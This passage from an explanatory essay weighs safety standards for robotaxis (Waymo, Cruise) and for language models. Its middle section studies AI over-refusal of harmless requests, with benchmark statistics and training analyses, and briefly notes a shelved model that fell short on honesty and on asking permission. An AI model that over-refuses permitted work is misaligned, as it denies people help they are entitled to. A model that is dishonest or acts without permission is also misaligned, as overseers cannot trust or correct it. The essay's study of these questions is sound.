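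Waymo's cars now resemble the better cars in the example, if the company's figures are right. Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
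| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious and can't always obtain them in time, so its count may be low. Five missed crashes would lower the reduction to 86%.

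#### How the benchmark works

The human rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the result.

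Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, each has had one crash in 100 miles. Dividing one crash by their combined 200 miles would make them look twice as safe as a robotaxi that also crashed once in 100 miles. Critics who compare Waymo's rate with national crashes per mile can make this mistake, which understates the crash rate of human drivers by a factor of about 1.8.

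The reported safety benefit of automated vehicles depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

#### Checks and objections

Outsiders can check much of this. Companies must report these crashes to the federal regulator, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the reports it used, so others can repeat the calculation. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, although Waymo's own researchers developed it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, mentioned earlier, is consistent with these results.

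The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer safety features therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

One objection is that the average driver is a low standard. Waymo says it can't produce a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its data therefore can't show whether its cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. In the invented figures at the start, careful drivers caused 60% fewer deaths than average ones, and an 82% reduction would be well above that. But the real difference between careful and average drivers might be larger.

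Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and none of the five cities has much snow. Correcting for these gaps would probably not turn an 82% reduction into an increase on the streets where Waymo already operates. The gaps matter more when people apply the figure to roads it doesn't cover, most importantly freeways.

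### The freeway order

Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so its 82% figure can't be used to judge California's freeway ban. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in the state in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed an earlier set of restrictions.

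The next month, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from entering highway construction zones, according to a TechCrunch report linked in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, Nusca reports.

The changes did not solve the problem. In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for carrying the public and for testing.

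Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the Highway 101 site, and said it had stopped freeway rides elsewhere to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applies only in California, so the wider pause was the company's own decision (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The other places affected are Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

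#### One skill or perfection

The order looks more like a demand for one specific skill than for perfection. It let Waymo keep operating on city streets, even though its cars still crash there. The DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept making the same mistake after the company had tried to correct it. To have the ban lifted, the company must show effective corrective action.

A competent human driver would rarely enter a closed lane where people are working. Human drivers do kill people in construction zones, where about 900 people die each year in the United States. But nobody has published how often human drivers enter closures by mistake, so there is no way to tell whether Waymo's cars were worse than average. Three of the cars entered the same closure, which suggests a fault shared by the whole fleet, so a lack of injuries at one site is little assurance that road crews at other sites are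 safe.

However, the DMV has not published how reliable the cars must be. If one more mistaken entry into a closure would bring the ban back, the standard is in practice no serious incidents, and a growing fleet will eventually fail it. A numerical target would avoid this, and unlike a limit on deaths, it would be easy to test. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. A hundred test cars, each passing ten construction sites a day, could collect those in three days, though the sites would have to be varied enough to represent those the cars will meet in service.

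After May, Waymo was already under strong pressure to get the correction right, with a recall under way and a valuable service suspended. It still put cars back on freeways with a correction that failed within four months. A better test in July would probably have helped more than additional pressure.

The ban probably leads to few extra deaths. Most passengers can still make the same trip on city streets in the same cars, and nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. If they are, the number of extra deaths will grow each month the ban continues after the fault is fixed.

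### When stopping is the hazard

On the freeway, Waymo's cars went ahead when they should have stopped. But during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, many of them stopped at dark junctions instead of proceeding. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars' 7,000 crossings without a crash are weak evidence that their caution prevented any. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles. If a mile contains ten junctions and every crash happens at one of them, that is 0.67 injury crashes per million junctions. Even if dark traffic lights made junctions 100 times as dangerous, human drivers would have averaged about half an injury crash in 7,000 crossings.

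There is also little evidence of harm from the stopped cars. They blocked traffic, but nobody has tied a death or serious injury to them. Waymo's crash data would miss much of the harm a stopped car can do, because the comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something hit the Waymo car. It leaves out a collision between two other drivers going around the car, or an ambulance arriving late because the car is in the way.

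A small difference in how often automated cars ask remote staff for help can determine whether the cars stall. Suppose 50 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total. At 90 requests a minute, cars get help almost at once. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to answer. If each car asked for help a fifth less often, there would be 96 requests a minute and no backlog. Slightly less caution at each junction would therefore leave far fewer junctions blocked. Hiring more staff would also work, but the company would have to pay them all year to cover a rare emergency.

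Ordinary driving is a better test of whether caution causes crashes. A car that brakes or stops unnecessarily may get hit from behind. Waymo reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. This 48% reduction is much smaller than the one at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. The figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from those in which it hit someone else. Needless braking may cause some rear-end crashes, but not enough to make Waymo's record on them worse than that of human drivers.

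All these figures come from city streets. A car that stops in a freeway lane is in much more danger because the traffic behind it is moving far faster, so a company can't safely make up for a car's failure to recognise a construction zone there by having it stop whenever it is unsure. A regulator who punished only mistaken entries into closures could encourage companies to do this.

### Federal rules

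The freeway order came from a state because the US federal government has never set a standard for how well automated vehicles must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers declare that their own cars comply, whereas the FAA certifies airliners itself. NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect, and it collects crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles. States decide whether the vehicles may use their roads, and some require much less than California does.

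Federal rules therefore regulate a vehicle's equipment strictly but barely regulate how it drives. A company can install its driving software in an ordinary car without asking NHTSA for permission, but it may need an exemption if it removes the steering wheel. Waymo's cars have kept their steering wheels. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, designed a vehicle without one and in August 2025 received an exemption for demonstration rides.

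Many of the equipment standards assume a human is driving. RAND reports that when Google asked how 17 of them applied to its self-driving cars, NHTSA replied that 11 might eventually need new rules. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to rewrite several standards for vehicles without manual controls. These changes could remove obstacles that have little to do with safety, but they would not test whether a car can recognise a road crew.

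Exemptions also limit how many cars a manufacturer can sell. RAND's account, from about 2017, describes one type that let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years if they were at least as safe as vehicles that met the standard. The House passed a bill in 2017 to make exemptions easier to get, but it never became law. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved another bill, which would set a limit of 90,000 vehicles a year and have companies write safety cases.

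Limiting the number of exempt cars leads to few extra deaths while the fleet is small. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, 5,000 exempt cars would cover 250 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even perfect cars could save only about three lives a year. Yet within 18 months of the first sales, the cars of a company that used its full allowance would have driven about 250 million miles. If nobody had died, that would be enough to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

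A fleet of 90,000 automated cars would drive 4.5 billion miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 56 deaths over that distance. Cars 80% safer would prevent about 45 of them, but a hidden flaw would affect 36 times as many vehicles as under the old annual limit. Congress could raise the limit in steps as a company's record grew. This would limit the damage from a bad design without delaying a good one for long.

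## Whether stricter refusal makes language models safer

When it is unclear whether a request to a language model is harmful, refusing seems safe, as stopping at a dark junction did for Waymo's cars. A developer who fears a scandal over one dangerous answer can train the model to refuse more often. Whether this makes people safer depends on how many dangerous answers the extra refusals prevent and how much help they deny people with harmless requests. Researchers therefore measure both harmful compliance, which is an unsafe answer to a harmful request, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless one.

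### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. At that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it on examples of good responses, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal and others a harmless request with a helpful answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the quantity that this training minimises as

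*α* × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − *α*) × (error on harmless requests),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. A developer who worries mainly about dangerous answers sets *α* high.

Most words in a harmful request are harmless. One example in the paper asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the training example links the whole request to a refusal, including "can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers call such wording a "refusal trigger".

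To test whether safety training teaches a model to react to a request's wording, researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to retrieve them legally. Before safety training, a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when harmless examples had 80% of the weight. Rewording the requests to be less like the originals lowered that figure to 45%, which showed that the model had learned to react partly to the wording, whatever the person wanted.

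Developers usually try to prevent this by adding harmless examples, but the choice of examples matters more than the number. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the Llama model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, it refused 1%. Across five sets of harmless requests, the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 29%, but the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so some of the 4.4% may have been safe answers without those phrases.

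#### What happens inside the model

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of over-refusal inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which converts it into a new list of numbers. In a small Llama 2 model, harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded risky formed distinct groups at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers. This suggests that the model has the information to tell them apart but loses some of it before responding. But the evidence comes from simplified plots of very long lists, and groups that overlap in a plot may be separate in the dimensions it leaves out.

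The researchers also measured the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. Examples of refusing harmful requests all push in much the same direction, so their effects add up. For a harmless request, let *m* be the logarithm of the probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small training step of size *η* on harmful requests changes *m* by about

*η* (*g*<sub>refuse</sub> − *g*<sub>answer</sub>) · *g*<sub>harmful</sub>,

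where *g*<sub>harmful</sub> is the combined gradient from the harmful examples, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless request. (A gradient shows how an example changes the parameters.) If the harmful examples push more towards refusing this request than towards answering it, the product is positive and a refusal becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues found this pattern for harmless requests that sound risky. A model can therefore drift towards refusing them even if every example in its training data is correct.

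Their remedy removes the shared refusal direction from the updates for harmless examples and trains the model to keep the two groups apart. It reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more than the next-best method, and safety was slightly better too. So at least some over-refusal is a training flaw that developers can correct without making the model less safe.

### What each extra catch costs

No model or filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so developers have to choose how cautious to be. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. One filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or 9,999. A stricter filter catches 99 but blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or 49,995. The stricter filter therefore blocks 39,996 more harmless requests to catch four more harmful ones, or about 10,000 for each.

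Wrongly refusing 10,000 requests to block one harmful answer is worthwhile if that answer would do more than 10,000 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. If each wrong refusal wastes two minutes, 10,000 of them waste about 333 hours, worth $10,000 at $30 an hour. Blocking an answer that only repeats what anyone can find in a library isn't worth that much, but blocking one that could help someone build a biological weapon is. If one in a million such answers led to an attack that killed 10,000 people, blocking each answer would save an average of 0.01 lives, worth about $130,000 at the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death.

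Wrong refusals can also lead to deaths. If one in a million led to a death because someone couldn't get advice about chest pain or an overdose, 10,000 wrong refusals would cause an average of 0.01 deaths, and the stricter filter would save no lives on balance.

The tradeoff also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests were harmful, the stricter filter would catch 400 more of them and wrongly refuse 39,600 more harmless ones, or 99 for each extra harmful request caught. A developer can therefore justify more caution on a topic that attracts a lot of misuse than across a whole service.

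#### Strictness and discernment

The two filters could be the same program with different cut-offs. Suppose the program gives every request a risk score, and the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are about four standard deviations apart. Lowering the cut-off for refusal catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A more accurate filter might move the averages five standard deviations apart.

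| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused, original filter | Harmless requests refused, sharper filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 19% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 40% | 10% |

With the original filter, raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% adds about 155,000 wrong refusals for each extra harmful request caught, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than 2 million. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, but a standard that demanded near-perfection only on harmful compliance would push a developer down the table towards a model that refuses a large share of all requests. The sharper filter can catch 99% of harmful requests with fewer wrong refusals than the original makes at 95%. Better discernment can reduce both kinds of error, whereas a stricter cut-off catches more harmful requests by wrongly refusing more harmless ones.

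### Two studies that seem to disagree

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, the first large test of over-refusal. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that still sounded risky. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless, and 80,000 passed. One of these asked for legitimate ways to protect assets from discovery. The researchers also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic ones that a model should refuse.

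The study tested 32 models from eight families, including the best available at the time. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also refused more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cut their refusals of hard harmless prompts from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Google's Gemini became much safer, but its refusals of hard harmless prompts rose from 10% to 88%. This suggests that most developers were changing how readily their models refused rather than making them better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones.

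In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no relationship between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Their May audit covered 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found a correlation of −0.032, indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.7%, though its appendix lists one model at 0.04%.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
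|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata, a model for Hindi speakers, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones, so frequent refusal isn't enough to make a model safe. It isn't always necessary either, since Qwen did well on both measures.

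#### Why the results differ

The studies defined failure differently. Cui and colleagues recorded whether a model refused a toxic prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded whether it produced harmful content, so a model that corrected the prompt's hateful premise without refusing passed their test. A model can do well on the second measure while refusing much less often.

OR-Bench and the audit also used different harmless prompts. OR-Bench's correlation comes from its hard prompts, which the researchers chose because leading models refused them. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the differences between models. Llama-3-8B refused 69% of those prompts, but only 11% of the OR-Bench prompts in the audit.

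The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata. A trade-off would appear in the audit as a negative correlation, because models that refused more would comply less. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the appendix figures is about −0.4. A rank correlation across all the models, the method OR-Bench used, is about −0.3. With so few models, either result could be due to chance, but there may still be a modest trade-off that the near-zero correlation doesn't show.

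Harmful compliance is also hard to measure. The audit used two language models as judges. Their over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356, mostly because the judges treated partial answers and answers with warnings differently. One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those numbers add up to more than 50, so the judges must have agreed in some of the cases.

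Neither study covers today's frontier models. Most models in the audit are small, and none is a proprietary system such as ChatGPT or Claude. OR-Bench included leading proprietary models, but developers have since replaced them several times.

The findings are compatible if tightening a given model causes more over-refusal, while models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. OR-Bench has some direct evidence of the first effect. Adding an instruction to be helpful and safe raised GPT-3.5's refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. For a large model from the French company Mistral, the increases were about 20 and 10 points, a much smaller rise in over-refusal relative to the gain in refusing toxic prompts.

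Over-refusal doesn't protect everyone equally either. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and a related model refused a statement of pride in being Jewish. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability. Some refusals prevent no harm, as when Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and said it could not help harm any living being.

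### Answering as much as is safe

Some requests have both legitimate and harmful uses. A shop owner might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, and so might a thief. A model that must either answer fully or refuse will either help the thief or fail the shop owner. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to avoid this choice when it trained GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the request, but it trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer, so GPT-5 could give general information while leaving out details that would make a crime easier. For example, the new policy allows it to describe in broad terms how car thieves work.

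In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores each answer's safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and suggests safe alternatives might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. A complete but clearly dangerous answer scores 1 and 0, for a reward of 0. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety limits, and gets little reward for bare refusals.

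This formula does not require near-perfection, because a useful enough answer can make up for a small safety breach. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8, a minor violation, would earn 0.8 and outscore the safe alternative. How well the formula works depends on whether the safety score falls steeply enough for dangerous content.

OpenAI compared a model trained with the method to one trained to refuse, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT on topics such as crime, hate and private data. The models differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the new method was safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses and about as safe on the others, except that it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. On 2,000 of the prompts, human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found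 its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 also did better than o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and they rated half as many of GPT-5's answers clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so the new training may explain only part of the improvement.

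The controlled test is good evidence that a developer can reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and used its own models for much of the grading. The automatic grading also gave a bare refusal the lowest helpfulness score, so a polite refusal with suggestions scored higher even if the person still didn't get what they needed. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, still judged one answer in ten unsafe on these difficult prompts.

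Another approach keeps the refusals but makes them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it responds, so that the model explains its refusal and offers constructive alternatives. Each wrong refusal then does less damage, though wrong refusals are no less frequent. In the filter example, halving that damage would make the stricter filter worthwhile for harms half as large.

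### Separate filters

A developer can also leave most of the caution to separate programs called classifiers. Anthropic trained some to check what people ask its Claude models and others to check what the models write. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the next generation refused 0.05% of live traffic in the first week. The second figure is lower, although one study counted conversations and the other live traffic, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

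A low average rate of extra refusals can hide a high rate for a small group. Koopman makes the same objection to average crash rates. If biologists held 1% of conversations and received all the extra refusals, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean that 38% of their conversations included an extra refusal.

#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic argues that refusing is not automatically safe. It considers the risks of an overly cautious model "just as real" as those of a harmful or dishonest one, because a model that could help cure diseases or create wealth does harm when it withholds that help.

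The document also suggests imagining everyone who might send a message and asking which response would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answers could do little harm. This is the same calculation as in the filter example. For a few of the most serious dangers, such as mass-casualty weapons, the constitution sets firm rules instead. It applies something like a near-perfection standard to a short list of harms and weighs risks against benefits for the rest.

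#### Claude Fable 5

The filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, were much more noticeable than the earlier classifiers. Most complaints about caution concerned the classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, which are separate from the model. In the system card, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" by the model itself in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. It also reports that responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, which a refusal rate wouldn't show.

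When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, recorded a higher rate, with switches on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain far more specialist questions than everyday use does, but specialists are the most likely to need the stronger model.

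Anthropic then tightened the filters and later loosened them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that Anthropic had brought the model back with a stricter classifier after the United States imposed export controls over a weakness in the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently concluded that most of the earlier blocks were not justified. It learned where the filter was too broad from two months of real use, which supports starting strict if the company then measures and corrects its mistakes.

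For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Anthropic says these classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. This is close to the third position, in which caution increases with the harm a system could do.

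In tests on difficult requests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. Better discernment should produce both improvements, although the comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier model. Refusals also cover only part of safety. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, had fallen short on honesty and on asking permission, and a model can refuse every harmful request and still fail in both ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

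### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A company that publishes a model's weights can't keep its own classifiers in front of every copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model the company's most capable open-weight model of the three-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot announced it in October 2026, amid growing fears that AI could speed up hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

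Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The company says this reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks, but the model probably kept some of that skill, because hacking draws on general programming ability. Moonshot had good reason to preserve programming ability, since it says the model rivals the best American models at coding.

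The removal affects every copy of the model, and therefore every user, from the day of release. Security staff use much the same knowledge to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic can adjust a filter for approved users, but Moonshot can't restore the knowledge in the published version for security staff alone. Tests of over-refusal won't detect this loss, because a model that lacks the knowledge gives a worse answer instead of refusing.

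## Whether pressure to look flawless makes developers hide failures

Much of the evidence about the safety of AI comes from the companies that sell it. Waymo counts its own crashes, and OpenAI and Anthropic decide which test results to publish. If the public punishes companies too harshly for admitting failures, a strict standard could reduce the number they report without reducing the number that happen.

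### When a company reports itself

A company that wants to minimise its losses will hide a fault if reporting it would cost more than hiding it would on average. In the earlier example, reporting the fault cost $10 million, while hiding it carried a 10% chance of a $30 million penalty for both the fault and the concealment, an average cost of $3 million.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the Harvard Law School economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out what a regulator should charge. A company that reports its own fault should pay slightly less than silence would cost it on average, perhaps $2.9 million here, and a company that gets caught should still pay the full $30 million. Companies then have a reason to report, and almost as much reason as before to prevent the fault. The regulator also saves the expense of detecting the companies that come forward,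 and they pay a known penalty instead of risking the full one.

But a regulator controls only part of the penalty. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million comes from lost customers and bad publicity. Even if the regulator waived its fine, reporting would cost twice as much as silence. To make reporting cheaper than silence, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 20% or the total penalty for a hidden fault above $60 million. It could also keep the report confidential, which would spare the company the bad publicity but leave its customers uninformed.

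The calculation treats a company as one person who knows the odds. The robotaxi company Cruise, the best-documented case in the AI industry, looked very different internally.

### The Cruise crash

In August 2023, California let Cruise, a driverless-car company mostly owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews, one had collided with a fire engine, and Cruise had agreed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet.

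On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later published a law firm's investigation of its response to the crash, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from detecting this. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would not have driven on.

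#### Who learned what

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian under it. Staff discussed this at a 6:00 meeting with more than 100 employees. The company's accounts to outsiders varied a good deal over the following weeks.

| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they got more |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | a video that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October |
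| NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator | the full video over a faulty connection, with no mention of the dragging | full video the same day, written account on 3 November |
| DMV | probably the full video over a faulty connection, with no mention of the dragging | full video on 13 October |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | the full video, several times, with answers to their questions | already had it |
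| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | a phone call that left out the dragging | full video on 19 October |

Press officers did not know that the statement about the car stopping immediately was false when they drafted it, but they kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon. Senior leaders had decided that morning not to correct the company's public account. When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to reply.

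Cruise's staff planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. Yet NHTSA had already asked by email how the car had behaved after the impact and whether it could tell that someone was trapped. In its notes preparing for the NHTSA meeting, Cruise called the dragging "the biggest issue". DMV officials insisted the video they saw had ended when the car first stopped, and said they learned of the rest from another agency. Employees told investigators that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV didn't notice.

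#### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the car's behaviour had revealed a danger and that the company had failed to disclose it. Full disclosure might therefore not have saved the permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the driving systems of 950 cars. Eleven employees who had some part in the briefings left, and in December the company announced it would cut 24% of its staff.

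The fines were much smaller. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accused Cruise of giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The commission asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the details, and Cruise eventually paid the full $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the legal maximum. At that daily rate, withholding the details for a full year would have cost about $2.7 million.

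Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid another $1.5 million because its first two written crash reports had left out the dragging. Two months later it agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The three fines came to about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million, and GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Fines of this size would do little to discourage a company with that much invested from hiding a failure.

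According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, GM itself had forfeited $900 million after admitting that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect in its ordinary cars. That was more than 400 times the total of Cruise's fines. Carmakers hid faults long before anyone expected a machine to drive perfectly.

When GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Cruise was already resuming operations by then. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the market GM left as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls". The crash and its aftermath probably contributed to the decision, but GM might have left the market anyway.

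#### Fear or poor leadership

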